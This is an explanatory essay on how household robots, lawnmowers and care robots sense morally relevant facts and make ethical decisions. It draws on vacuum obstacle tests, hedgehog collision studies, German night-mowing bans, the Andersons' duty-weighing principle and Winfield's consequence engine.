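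The manufacturers' descriptions go further. Dreame's *Best Robot Vacuums With Obstacle Avoidance (2026)* says the X60 can handle "just about anything you put in front of it". Product descriptions for Narwal and MOVA claim that the robots recognize more than 300 objects. That number doesn't show how often the robots miss each object or detect it when it isn't there.

A perfect score on 24 objects is also weak evidence of reliability. If each object counts as one independent trial, a robot that fails to avoid one object in ten would still avoid all 24 about 8% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails on fewer than 1% of such objects, testers would need about 300 successes in a row. Reviewers can disagree about the same robot. Vacuum Wars gives the Ecovacs X12 OmniCyclone 23 out of 24 and TechRadar praises its "great obstacle avoidance", while Gizmodo lists "poor object avoidance"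 among its faults.

Another Ecovacs model shows both kinds of error. The *Ecovacs DEEBOT X9 PRO OMNI Robot Vacuum Review* (2026) from RTINGS rates its obstacle handling as great overall but finds that it runs over pet waste on carpets. With its AI features switched on, it also mistakes large piles of debris for obstacles and doesn't clean them. A lower threshold for "obstacle" might keep it from running over some pet waste, but would probably leave even more debris on the floor. The robot also mistook thick carpet for a drop, and the testers had to cover its downward-facing sensors before it would clean there. Three more RTINGS reviews, the *Ecovacs DEEBOT X8 PRO OMNI Robot Vacuum Review*, the *Ecovacs DEEBOT X11 OmniCyclone Robot Vacuum Review* and the *Ecovacs DEEBOT T80 OMNI Robot Vacuum Review* (2026), also report unreliable avoidance of pet waste. Pet waste is larger than a ladybird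 and doesn't move, and manufacturers have a strong commercial reason to detect it reliably.

Lanctot's list contains no living things, and Vacuum Wars mentions none among its objects, so these tests can't show how often a robot would miss a beetle. But Vacuum Wars finds that very small toys, low objects and objects that blend into the floor are among the hardest to avoid, and that a patterned carpet makes recognition harder. A small brown beetle on a patterned carpet combines all of these difficulties. Consumer Reports still tells owners to pick up clothes and toys before they start the robot, but owners can't remove beetles they haven't noticed. Researchers have tested robotic lawnmowers with hedgehogs, which are much bigger than beetles.

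Bendel admits in his 2016 paper that the sensors must improve, but he also writes that the machine has "no problem" determining an animal's size, its species or whether it is rare. The product tests support the admission. Sensors have improved since he wrote, but if the best robots of 2026 still occasionally miss household objects, a robot under a sofa is unlikely to identify insect species reliably. Rarity is even harder to determine because no sensor measures it. The robot has to identify the species and then look up whether it is rare, so if it misidentifies the species, it looks up the wrong one.

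### From warmth to consent

Some morally relevant facts are much easier to detect with sensors than others. The easiest are presence, size and warmth, because each is close to something a sensor measures directly. Species is the next easiest. An animal's species is fixed and usually visible, so developers can train a model on labelled pictures.

Injury and sleep are harder to detect because they are states and often look alike. An injured lizard and a resting one may both lie still. The robot can wait for movement, but a healthy animal may stay still for a long time and an injured one may twitch. A dead ladybird also looks much like a living one that isn't moving, and the robot needs to spare only the living one.

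Distress, consent, intention and ownership are the hardest morally relevant facts to infer from sensor readings. Sensors give only indirect signs of them, and the same signs fit several explanations that call for different actions. Three household cases show the problem.

In the first case, an elderly man lives alone with a robot that watches for falls. A depth sensor can measure how close his body is to the floor and how fast it got there. He may have fallen, or he may be exercising or looking for something under the bed. The longer he stays still, the more likely it is that he fell, but if he is injured, waiting for better evidence leaves him on the floor longer. The threshold formula also applies here, and H is far greater than for a ladybird, so the robot should act on a much lower probability. But a false alarm is also worse, since it may bring an ambulance or a frightened daughter to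 his home.

A sensor in the pillbox can detect that today's tablet is still there at noon, but not why. The patient may have forgotten it, in which case a reminder helps. She may also have refused it because it makes her dizzy, in which case repeated reminders put pressure on her, or her doctor may have told her to stop taking it. If she says "no" aloud, speech recognition can register the word, but it can't determine whether she understands the consequences or is confused that day, which a good nurse would want to know. An empty compartment doesn't prove that she took the tablet, because she may have thrown it away.

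The third case is a guest who doesn't want to be filmed. A camera can detect a person in the room but not whether they consent, because consent has no particular appearance. Bendel's photo drone avoids the problem with a stricter rule, which is never to photograph people. The rule replaces a fact that the machine can't sense with one that it often can, and designers could use the same approach elsewhere. However, the drone also doesn't photograph people who would like a picture. The approach also doesn't entirely work for a robot that relies on its camera to find people, because the robot has to record an image of the guest, at least briefly, to detect them.

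Researchers have studied in detail how robots can infer ownership from indirect evidence. In *COOL* (2026), a robot infers who owns an object by observing over a long period where it lies and who handles it, without anyone labelling the objects. *Whose Is This?* (2026) describes a household robot that estimates ownership from context and asks the user when it is uncertain. The test used a simulated home, records of how people use and move objects in daily life, and true owners assigned by hand. A mug that one person uses every morning is an easy case, but a birthday present hidden in someone else's wardrobe would mislead any method based on place and use.

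*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (2018) describes a robot that reasons in the opposite direction, from rules to facts. The robot already has a rule against throwing away things that belong to somebody. When a person stops it from throwing away a cup, it uses Bayes' rule to infer that the cup probably has an owner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot initially gave the cup a 30% chance of having an owner, and that other rules protect 10% of ownerless objects. The prohibition then raises the probability to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 81%. The robot can thus infer a fact that no sensor measures, but only because a person who knew the answer stepped in.

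### The privacy cost of better sensing

The sensors that supply the most facts about a home also record the most about the people in it. A camera that can recognise a ladybird can also record a person in the bathroom, while an ultrasonic sensor can't film anyone but is unable to distinguish a beetle from a crumb.

In February 2026 the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal tried to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. Fortune (2026) reports that DJI's servers accepted him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could have opened live camera feeds, switched on microphones and compiled floor plans of strangers' homes, but he reported the flaw instead. In its launch announcement, published by the public-relations agency PIABO, DJI had promised two-factor authentication the first time a user opens the camera and encryption of the video during transmission.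 Neither measure helped, because the error was in the server's permissions. According to Engadget's *Robot vacuums have a major privacy problem you should be aware of*, the server recognised a legitimate customer but failed to restrict him to his own device. DJI says it fixed the problem with two updates on 10 February.

Digital Trends' *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* describes a similar weakness in vacuums made by SharkNinja. An attacker with physical access to one robot could extract its certificate and use it to remotely access other robots in the same region, including their camera feeds and home maps. The researcher who found the flaw saw more than 1.5 million devices in one region within a day, and about 673,000 of them responded in a way that suggested they would accept remote commands. He could not confirm that all of these were vulnerable. SharkNinja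 had not fixed the flaw when the article appeared, months after he reported it.

Manufacturers can reduce the risk by processing images on the robot. Engadget cites Matic, which promises this in its privacy policy, with exceptions such as when the owner consents to using the app remotely. Manufacturers can also limit what the software looks for. Dyson says its robot's camera captures images only to recognise objects, with "no human or facial recognition". But a robot that doesn't recognise people can't follow the rule "do not film people" or detect that someone has fallen.

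Recorded facts can be sensitive even without images. Engadget reports that iRobot's privacy policy allows connected robots to send the company room names, the robot's movements and the objects it has detected. An entry such as "ladybird, kitchen, 10:15" harms nobody, but a care robot's entry of "person on the floor, bedroom, 03:10" or "tablet not taken" would be medical information about someone who may never have agreed to its collection.

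## Can a robotic lawnmower spare a hedgehog?

Robotic lawnmowers injure hedgehogs, even though a hedgehog should be far easier for a machine to detect than a ladybird. An adult weighs 600 grams or more, its body is warm, and it usually stays put when something approaches. The mowers run on batteries and are so quiet that many owners use them at night, when hedgehogs come out to feed. For hedgehogs, unlike ladybirds, the prototype can be compared with commercial machines and published collision tests.

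### The HAPPY HEDGEHOG prototype

Between June 2019 and January 2020, four students at Bendel's school built HAPPY HEDGEHOG, a mower that stops when it detects a hedgehog. *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, a page of project notices on the Robophilosophy blog, describes how it works. The mower uses a thermal camera to find warm objects, then examines them with an image-recognition model that the students trained on hundreds of photos. A lamp on top helps at night. The original plan also mentioned driving the hedgehog away and informing the owner.

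The two checks complement each other better than LADYBIRD's colour and dot checks because they depend on different physical quantities. A clump of brown leaves may look like a hedgehog, but it is no warmer than the grass around it. The thermal camera should raise few false alarms at night, when hedgehogs are about, because few things on a lawn are warm then. Stones and flowerpots heated by the sun would set it off much more often on a summer afternoon.

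Image recognition removes false alarms, but the mower then spares fewer kinds of animals. A leveret (a young hare) is warm and keeps still in the grass, but because it isn't a hedgehog, the model could let the mower continue. A mower that stopped for every warm object would spare the leveret too, and it wouldn't need image recognition. Neither version would protect toads and frogs, which are about as cool as the ground.

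According to the Robophilosophy blog, the prototype can identify a hedgehog "quite accurately". The prototype supports the narrow claim, but the blog gives no rate of misses or false alarms, so it could miss one hedgehog in ten or one in a thousand. The blog mentions that the project paper, presented in March 2021, covers "obvious weaknesses", but doesn't name them. Some probably concern detection. Spines insulate, so a hedgehog's back gives off less heat than its face. Tall grass can hide the animal from both cameras, and young hedgehogs, which the project particularly wanted to protect, take up less of the picture.

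### What commercial mowers do to a hedgehog

The best measurements come from tests of ordinary mowers on dead hedgehogs. *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of 18 models on hedgehogs that had died in Danish rescue centres. The researchers thawed the animals and sorted them into four weight classes, from dependent young under 200 grams to large adults of 900 grams and more. They laid each hedgehog on its side, first with its back to the mower and then with its belly to it, and finally stood it upright facing the mower. In most tests the mower started three metres away, so that it reached the hedgehog at full speed with its blades turning.

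Each model went through 12 tests, which makes 216 in all. Adding up the results for the individual models gives these totals:

| Damage category | What happened | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mower turned away without touching the hedgehog | 0 |
| 1–2 | It nudged or flipped the hedgehog, then turned away | 107 |
| 3 | It drove onto the hedgehog without breaking the skin | 28 |
| 4 | Its blades wounded the hedgehog | 45 |
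| A | It drove over a young hedgehog small enough to fit under the blades | 36 |

The wounds ranged from small punctures to severed legs and, in one case, partial decapitation. Rasmussen and colleagues point out that even a puncture can kill a hedgehog if it becomes infected.

No mower detected a hedgehog before touching it, including the one model with a camera. Leaving out category A, that model wounded the hedgehog in 3 of its 11 tests, nearly the same rate as the models without a camera (42 of 169). Individual models differed much more. The Gardena Sileno Life did no damage in ten tests, while the Honda Miimo HRM 3000 wounded the hedgehog in eight of nine. Ten tests without damage are encouraging, but the true injury rate could still be as high as about one in four.

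The type of blade made a bigger difference than any sensor. Fixed blades wounded the hedgehog in 27 of 50 tests. Pivoting blades, which fold away when they hit something harder than grass, wounded it in 18 of 130. Mowers with a skid plate, which shields the blades from hard objects, wounded it in 1 of 38. Pivoting blades and skid plates both work without the mower having to detect the hedgehog.

These comparisons are less reliable than they look because the helpful features tend to occur together and the analysis treats a dozen tests of one mower as separate evidence about its blades. A second study, *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2023), allowed for differences between models and found no technical feature with a clear effect. But only 2 of the 19 models in the new tests had fixed blades, so the earlier result would have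 been hard to confirm.

The second study used six positions and hedgehogs of 250 to 600 grams, the weight of newly independent young. Again some models caused injuries and others did not, and again the mowers had to touch the hedgehog to detect it, with one exception. That mower turned away in time, but it drove onto the hedgehog when the researchers repeated the test, so they suspect it had first reacted to something larger in the background, such as their own camera. None of the 19 mowers had camera vision. The risk of injury was highest for hedgehogs about 7 cm tall and fell for taller ones. Overall, models the team was testing for the first time did less harm than the older ones.

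With about ten tests per model, the researchers couldn't estimate each mower's injury rate precisely. They simulated larger experiments and found that certainty improved much more slowly after about 50 trials. For a mower that injures a quarter of the hedgehogs it meets, the usual formula for a proportion gives a 95% margin of error of about ±27 percentage points after 10 trials, ±12 after 50 and ±8 after 100.

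### What a dead hedgehog cannot test

A thawed hedgehog cadaver gives off no body heat for a thermal camera to detect, so HAPPY HEDGEHOG might run over one even if it reliably stopped for live animals. Researchers can use cadavers to measure what a mower does on contact and to test ultrasound or an ordinary camera, but not to assess thermal detection. Both studies also took place in daylight, which is easier for a camera than a dark garden.

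The test location may also have biased the results. In the second study, the team tested 17 of the 19 models at the headquarters of Husqvarna, whose brand name is on six of them. Only Husqvarna and STIHL had agreed to supply mowers. But the first study took place in private gardens, and the team found no evidence that injury rates differed between the two studies, which makes a large bias less likely.

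Tests on dead hedgehogs also can't show whether live ones would run away. To find out, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023), in *Facing Danger*, removed the blades from a Husqvarna mower and drove it towards 50 rehabilitated hedgehogs, twice each. The mower approached at 38 cm per second, and the team stopped it half a metre away, or one metre away for the first ten animals. In 43 of the 100 encounters, the hedgehog was upright with its head tucked in, the posture in which the team had placed it. It ran away in 15 and curled up in one. In most of the others, it stood upright and lifted its snout towards the mower or to one side.

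German authorities commonly justify night-mowing bans by stating that hedgehogs curl up instead of fleeing, as Bremen does in its order. The experiment contradicts the claim about curling up, at least until the mower is half a metre away, though a hedgehog might still curl up on contact. The more important claim, that hedgehogs don't flee, held in 85% of the encounters, even though hedgehogs can run at up to 50 metres per minute, faster than Husqvarna's mowers. The animals behaved more timidly in the second encounter, so some may learn to avoid mowers. The starting posture may have influenced the results, and 35 of the 50 hedgehogs were young, hand-raised animals.

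Because of this behaviour, a motion sensor, which might help to tell a ladybird from a crumb, would miss most of these hedgehogs. But at 38 cm per second the mower needs more than two and a half seconds to cover a metre, so a recognition system that spots the hedgehog at that distance can be fairly slow and still stop the machine.

### A crash test for mowers

Rasmussen and colleagues used their results to propose a standard safety test, which they want included in the European safety standard for robotic mowers. The test replaces cadavers with two dummies, one 7 cm tall and under 400 grams, the other at least 10 cm tall and over 600 grams. Each dummy stands on a coconut mat three metres in front of the mower. The tester runs 20 trials with the dummy facing the mower and 20 with it turned to each side, for 60 trials per dummy and 120 in total. A mower can be labelled safe for hedgehogs only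 if every result falls in categories 0 to 2, and it fails the test if any trial produces a wound.

The pass mark is strict, at 120 trials without a bad result. A mower that drove onto one hedgehog in 20 would almost never pass, though one that drove onto one in 100 would pass about 30% of the time. But the test allows a mower to nudge or flip a hedgehog, so one with good bumpers and harmless blades can earn the label without detecting anything at a distance. That is defensible if the aim is to prevent injuries. The test also leaves out dependent young under 200 grams, which no mower in the first study detected.

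The dummy is a problem for testing mowers that recognise animals. The version in development has no head, and its front and back are identical. A model trained on photos of real hedgehogs might not recognise it. A manufacturer could train a model to recognise the dummy, but that would show little about how well the model recognises live animals. Thermal cameras would need a heated dummy. The researchers warn that a faulty dummy could lead manufacturers to make changes that harm hedgehogs.

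### Mowers with cameras in 2025 and 2026

Manufacturers now sell mowers with much better sensors than the mowers in either study had. ifun.de's *Mähroboter* lists several of their claims. Eufy says the camera on its E15 detects pets and smaller wild animals, MOVA says it combines several sensors to recognise hundreds of types of object, and Segway says its Navimow i210 uses image recognition. None of these descriptions includes a miss rate for hedgehogs.

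There is little independent evidence. *Igel vor Mährobotern wirksam schützen* ("Protecting hedgehogs effectively from robotic mowers"; Ebner, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), a motion that the Green group put to the German parliament in May 2026, summarises two rounds of testing. In a German test in 2025, none of five models avoided hedgehogs reliably. More recent tests of new models showed substantial progress, especially for those that combine cameras with laser sensors. The motion gives no numbers for either round, but its acknowledgement of progress deserves some weight because its sponsors were arguing for stricter rules. They also note that Germany still has no standard test that buyers could use to identify safe mowers.

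Owners can't easily tell whether their mower spares hedgehogs, because they are more likely to notice its false alarms than its misses. If it stops for a flowerpot, they see a patch of uncut grass the next morning, but they will probably see no sign of a hedgehog it has cut. Stadt Ansbach, the administration of a Bavarian city, explains in its 2026 mowing order that injured hedgehogs usually crawl into hiding and that other animals often eat the dead ones.

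Injury counts have the same gap. The Schwandorf district authority in Bavaria cites a rescue station that took in 70 hedgehogs with mower injuries by early September 2025 and about 90 in 2024. The city of Karlsruhe says it has received no reports of hedgehogs injured by mowers. These reports don't show how many hedgehogs encounter a mower or what share of them are hurt.

### A rule that needs only a clock

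A much simpler machine could protect most hedgehogs by not mowing at night. Its decision tree has one question, whether it is dark or nearly dark, which the machine can check using a clock and a table of sunset times. It doesn't need a camera, a learned model or a probability threshold.

Whether recognition does better depends on two quantities. Suppose a mower would meet *n* hedgehogs in a season if it worked at night, and *d* if it worked the same number of hours by day. If recognition has a miss rate of *m*, a night mower with recognition fails to spare *nm* hedgehogs, and a day mower without it fails to spare *d*. Recognition at night is better only if

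m < d / n

With invented figures of 20 encounters by night and one by day, a mower that relies on its camera would have to miss fewer than 5% of hedgehogs to do better than one that works only by day. Even 50 trials without a miss would be consistent with a true miss rate of almost 6%. Combining the two methods is worthwhile because it reduces the number of hedgehogs not spared to *dm*, the daytime encounters multiplied by the miss rate. But most of the benefit comes from mowing only by day, which doesn't depend on how well the camera works.

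Local authorities in Germany have adopted this rule in several versions. The Gießen district's order, *Allgemeinverfügung zum Verbot der nächtlichen Inbetriebnahme von Mährobotern* (2026), bans robotic mowing from half an hour before sunset until half an hour after sunrise. Marburg and Hanau use the same hours, according to WNOZ's *Nachtfahrverbot für Mähroboter soll Igel schützen*. Stadt Erlangen's *Allgemeinverfügung* bans it from 7 p.m. to 8 a.m. all season. Fixed hours are easier to remember but fit the seasons badly. In June, Erlangen's order forbids mowing in bright evening sunshine, and by the end of October it allows mowing for about two hours after sunset. Stadt Ansbach compromises by setting separate hours for each month from March to November.

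The ban restricts owners less than it may seem to. Ansbach's timetable leaves 15 hours a day for mowing in June and 8 in November. Owners can't have the lawn mown while they sleep, and they have to share the garden with the machine during the day. But the ban also protects animals that a hedgehog detector would ignore. Gießen's order explicitly includes amphibians, which a thermal camera can't pick out either.

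Limiting mowing to daytime doesn't protect animals that are out in daylight, such as leverets, fledglings and the occasional hedgehog. Rasmussen and colleagues therefore advise owners to check the lawn before mowing as well as keeping the mower off it at night. Animal recognition would be most useful here, as a second safeguard alongside the daytime limit.

### Who makes sure the mower stays parked

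German law forbids injuring or killing hedgehogs. As Stadt Ansbach explains, it protects each individual animal, not just the population. Fines can reach €50,000, even for negligence. Bendel would let the owner decide which animals a household machine spares, but a hedgehog slider on a morality menu would offer owners in Germany a choice they don't legally have.

Authorities disagree about whether a night ban adds anything to that law. In Switzerland, Tierwelt's *Mähroboter und Igel* (2026) reports that the government of the canton of Bern rejected a ban in November 2026. The government argued that existing law already punishes people who harm a hedgehog, while a ban would punish behaviour that is only potentially dangerous. It also lacks the staff to enforce a ban. The cantonal parliament has yet to decide. Ansbach argues that a penalty for actual harm comes too late and that the authorities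 seldom learn of the harm anyway. Ansbach has the stronger case here, because a penalty for an injury that nobody discovers will deter few people. But Bern is right that a ban is also hard to enforce. Stadt Karlsruhe reports that Cologne has recorded no violations of the ban it introduced in October 2024, which could mean either that everyone complies or that nobody checks gardens at night.

Ebner and colleagues propose requiring manufacturers to program new mowers from 2027 so that they can't run at night, whatever the owner's settings, with exceptions for sports clubs. Many mowers already on the market could receive the same restriction through a software update, because they have a light sensor or get sunset times through an app. This would deal with most of the enforcement problem, since an inspector could test one mower of each model instead of watching thousands of gardens. Germany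 currently has no national ban. According to Mittelrhein-Tageblatt's *Igelschutz*, an earlier federal draft failed when the governing coalition collapsed.

Some local rules make an exception for mowers that can recognise animals. In Belgium, Ville de Fleurus' *Règlement relatif à la protection animale* (2024) restricts only mowers without a device for avoiding wildlife. Ansbach lets a mower run at night if it can detect animals and either stop or steer round them at a safe distance. The owner must notify the city and send supporting documents such as data sheets and photos. Ansbach reasons that such a mower can't injure a protected animal, so banning it would be disproportionate.

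The exception is fair in principle because it limits the ban to dangerous mowers. But a data sheet contains the manufacturer's own claims, and according to the same order, the technical solutions manufacturers point to often don't protect animals well enough. Ebner and colleagues want certified hedgehog safety to be a condition of sale by 2030. Until a standard test exists, the exception allows mowers with no published miss rate to run during the hours when they will meet the most hedgehogs.

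## Robots that weigh duties or predict consequences

A fixed decision tree suits a mower because one fact, that a hedgehog is in the way, determines what it should do. A robot that hands out medicine faces a harder choice when a patient refuses a dose. It must weigh her health, which is a reason to press her, against her right to decide, and how much each matters depends on the drug and the patient.

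Researchers have built two kinds of decision logic for choices like this. Michael and Susan Anderson, a computer scientist and a philosopher, score each action against several duties and use a learned principle to rank the actions. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and his colleagues give the robot a simulator that predicts the consequences of each action. Both groups have run their logic on real robots.

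### Duties as numbers

The Andersons start from the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, an obligation people should meet unless a stronger one overrides it. For medical cases, they take three duties from a standard account of biomedical ethics: avoid harming the patient, promote her welfare, and respect her autonomy (her freedom to decide for herself).

Their early programs handled a single dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

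Each action has a score for each duty, from +2 (the action strongly satisfies the duty) to −2 (it strongly violates it). To compare two actions, the program subtracts one set of scores from the other. Suppose a patient refuses a treatment partly because she fears needles, and she will come to some harm without it. For the duties to avoid harm, promote welfare and respect autonomy, in that order, accepting her refusal might score (−1, 0, +1) and trying again to persuade her (+1, 0, −1). Subtracting the first set from the second gives (+2, 0, −2), so trying again does better on avoiding harm and worse on respecting autonomy.

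### A principle learned from four cases

Ethicists judge which action is right in a few cases, because these numbers don't determine that. A technique called inductive logic programming then searches for a rule that fits the ethicists' answers.

Each judged case provides two examples. The rule must rank the right action above the wrong one, and it must not rank the wrong action above the right one. The program starts with a rule so general that it ranks every action above every other, then narrows it until it fits all the examples.

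Suppose the ethicists say the worker should try again with the patient above. The rule then has to accept the difference (+2, 0, −2) and reject its reverse, (−2, 0, +2). A rule that requires a harm difference of at least 1 does both.

Another patient might face the same harm but refuse entirely by her own choice. Accepting her refusal scores +2 for autonomy, and the ethicists say the worker should accept it. The difference in favour of trying again is (+2, 0, −3), which still passes the harm test, so the program adds a second condition that the autonomy difference must be at least −2. It also needs a clause for choosing to accept, such as an autonomy difference of at least 3 in its favour.

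These scores are invented, but the Andersons' program worked in this way. Their scoring scheme allowed 18 possible cases. The program learned from four of them and then gave the answer that the Andersons counted as correct in the other 14. In words, the principle is that a health worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would violate the duty to avoid harm at all, or seriously violate the duty to promote welfare. With scores like those above, we can write it as three clauses. One action is preferable to another if:

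- its autonomy score is at least 3 higher, or
- its harm score is at least 1 higher and its autonomy score is no more than 2 lower, or
- its welfare score is at least 3 higher and its autonomy score is no more than 2 lower.

This is much more compact than a tree with a branch for each combination of scores. A doctor can also read it and object to a particular clause. But getting 14 cases out of 14 right is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all 18 cases are versions of one dilemma with different scores. The Andersons took the correct answers from a discussion by two bioethicists and assumed that others in the field would agree.

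### A refused dose

The Andersons first used the principle in MedEthEx, a program that advises a human user. They then used it in EthEl, which reminds a patient to take medication and decides when a refusal is serious enough to report. They treated notifying a doctor or other overseer as equivalent to trying again in the original dilemma.

For each drug, a doctor enters into EthEl when the patient should take it, how much harm could follow if she doesn't, and how many hours that harm would take to occur. The doctor also enters the same two figures for the expected benefit. EthEl uses them to change the scores as time passes, so a late dose may justify a reminder after four hours but not after one.

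Suppose a patient's infection makes her somewhat confused, and she refuses the antibiotic due at noon. The doctor has entered considerable harm and considerable loss of benefit, both after six hours. If the scores change steadily, accepting the refusal scores −1 on harm and welfare at 3 p.m. and −2 on both at 6 p.m. By then she has refused several reminders, so we assume that another one would probably not work. The invented scores are again in the order harm, welfare, autonomy:

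| Action | 3 p.m. | 6 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | −1, −1, +1 | −2, −2, +1 |
| Remind her again | +1, +1, 0 | −1, −1, 0 |
| Notify the carer | +1, +1, −1 | +2, +2, −1 |

At 3 p.m., reminding beats accepting because the difference of (+2, +2, −1) satisfies the harm clause, and notifying beats accepting in the same way. The robot has no clause for choosing between notifying and reminding, which differ only by one point on autonomy. If it settles such ties in favour of autonomy, it reminds her. At 6 p.m., notifying beats reminding by (+3, +3, −1) and accepting by (+4, +4, −2), so the robot calls the carer.

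If the drug is instead a vitamin that does only a little good, accepting might score (0, −1, +1) and reminding (0, +1, 0). The welfare difference of 2 is too small to satisfy the third clause, and the tie rule favours accepting.

Now suppose the patient with the infection isn't confused at all, so accepting scores +2 on autonomy. At 6 p.m. notifying still beats reminding, and reminding beats accepting by (+1, +1, −2). But accepting beats notifying, because its autonomy score is 3 higher. These preferences form a circle, so the robot has no best action. The clauses came from choices between two actions, where a circle can't occur, and nothing in the training cases prevents one when there are three. The Andersons' later robot ranks a longer list of actions with principles learned from other cases. Those principles may contain no circles, but developers have to check, because a program can't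 sort actions reliably if the preferences are circular.

### Who supplies the scores

In 2007 the Andersons wrote that their concern was "the ethical decision making itself, rather than how a machine would gather the information" it needs. They defended this separation by arguing that even complete information wouldn't make a machine behave ethically. That is true, but the machine also needs correct scores. If the robot mistakes a confused patient for a competent one, it applies its principle perfectly and still leaves her without the antibiotic.

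In EthEl, a doctor provides the figures for harm and benefit. This is sensible because a doctor's estimate of the effects of a missed dose is much more reliable than one based on sensor readings. The score for autonomy depends on why the patient refuses, which a machine can infer only from indirect signs.

The later eldercare robot has to produce more of the scores itself. It runs on a Nao, a humanoid robot about 60 cm tall. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, present the process as a chain. Sensors produce perceptions, software turns the perceptions into a table with one row of duty scores for each action, and the principle picks the preferable row. Anderson and Anderson, in *Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, list seven duties for the robot:

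- honour commitments
- stay ready for use
- minimise harm
- maximise possible good
- minimise the time without interaction
- respect autonomy
- minimise persistent immobility

The robot uses the learned principle to rank its possible actions and carries out the top one. It is more flexible than EthEl because it weighs charging its battery against reminding the patient or checking on someone who hasn't moved for a while.

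A robot can score some duties much better than others. It can measure its battery level and time how long someone has sat still, but it has no comparable measurement for respect for autonomy. The principle nevertheless treats a −1 for readiness and a −1 for autonomy as equally certain.

*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes a simulated and a physical version of the robot. The physical version supports the narrow claim for a care task, at least as a prototype, because it uses real sensors and makes real movements. Testing the reliability claim would require measuring how often the software scores an action wrongly in a home with a real patient.

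Anderson and Anderson also built GenEth, a program that develops principles for other fields by questioning ethicists about cases. They checked the results with an "Ethical Turing Test", named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by comparing its answers with a person's. In their early plans for such a test, they proposed comparing the machine's answers with a trained ethicist's. The test can show that a principle matches expert judgement once someone has described the case, but not whether a robot could describe the case correctly.

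### Simulating each action before choosing

Winfield's robots use predicted consequences rather than a list of duties. The method grew out of an example in which a person is about to walk into a hole in the pavement. A bystander can step in because she can predict what will happen if she doesn't. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a robot the same ability with a "consequence engine", a simulator that runs alongside the robot's normal controller.

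The engine repeats the following loop every half second:

1. It takes the current positions and directions of the robot and everyone nearby.
2. It simulates one action that the robot could take next, together with the movements of the others.
3. It scores the predicted outcome for the robot and for each person.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for all the other available actions.
5. It applies a safety and ethics rule to the scores and passes the result to the controller, which moves the robot.

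In the team's illustration, 0 means safe, 4 a low-speed collision and 10 a fall into the hole. A human is walking towards the hole, and the robot can choose among four actions:

| Robot's action | Outcome for robot | Outcome for human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous for the human. Here the human's scores differ, so the robot moves ahead right and deliberately gets in her way, even though standing still would be safer for the robot. If the robot were too far away to reach her, all four of her scores would be 10. She would then be "equally safe" under the rule, and the robot would protect itself, which is reasonable because it can't help her.

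The team compares this rule to Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. But they don't claim the robot is ethical in a sense a philosopher would accept.

The simulator's speed limits how much the robot can consider. It ran about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second of computing produced 300 seconds of simulation. Each action was simulated for 10 seconds, so the robot could test about 30 actions. In the trials, these were movements to points on a 6 × 5 grid around the hole and the robot's goal.

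### One rescue or two

The trials used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. Robot A had the consequence engine. Other e-pucks, called H and H2, stood in for humans and could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole. The hole was a 60 cm square that existed only in the software.

Robot A got the other robots' positions from a Vicon motion-capture system that tracked reflective markers on the robots. The team programmed the hole's location into the simulator, which ran on a laptop connected by Wi-Fi. Robot A used its own infrared sensors to avoid nearby obstacles, but it was otherwise given the morally relevant facts. This was a fair test of the decision logic, but it didn't test the kind of sensing that a ladybird detector depends on.

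When one robot, H, was in danger, A changed course, blocked H and then continued to its goal. Winfield and colleagues report that A succeeded in every run but don't say how many runs they did, so its true failure rate could be considerable.

With two endangered robots, A did much worse. Winfield's blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014) gives the results of 33 runs:

| Result | Runs | Share |
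|---|---|---|
| A rescued both | 3 | 9% |
| A rescued one | 16 | 48% |
| A rescued neither | 14 | 42% |

In the runs where A rescued neither robot, it usually had time to save one. A started towards H, recalculated half a second later, turned towards H2, and ran out of time to reach either. Winfield calls this dithering. The experiment was designed to make the two dangers almost equal, so small changes in position were enough to reverse their ranking. The successful runs depended partly on chance, because A detected one robot's danger first when that robot happened to start slightly earlier.

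The team left out a rule for breaking ties because they thought ethicists rather than engineers should decide whom to save. Engineers shouldn't quietly decide whose life comes first, but a robot could pick one of the two at random and stick to its choice without valuing either life more highly. That would probably have prevented most of the 14 failures. Leaving the rule out also had a moral consequence, since the robot often saved nobody.

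### Humanoid robots and a dangerous order

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, repeated the idea with two Nao robots and added obedience. One robot played the human and could tell the other aloud to go to one of two tables, one of which the software treated as dangerous. The "ethical layer", the part of the program that simulates and checks actions, ran about once a second.

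The four experiments tested the order of priority among Asimov's laws:

- With no order and no human in danger, the robot avoided the dangerous table.
- When the human ordered it to go there, it went.
- When the human walked towards the dangerous table, the robot blocked the way, even though this brought it closer to the danger.
- When the human had ordered it to the other table but was walking into danger, the robot blocked the human first and then carried out the order.

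The robot behaved as intended in the published runs. The paper plots five runs for an experiment, and even five straight successes are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 45%. The team didn't repeat the dilemma with two endangered humans. To prevent needless switching, they made the layer impose an action only if its score was at least 0.2 higher than the next best. With two humans in equal danger, this safeguard might stop the dithering, or it might keep the layer from imposing any rescue at all.

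The robots again relied on external tracking for their positions. Four overhead cameras followed reflective beads on both robots' helmets 30 times a second. To infer which table the "human" robot was heading for, the other robot compared the direction of the "human's" gaze with the direction of each table.

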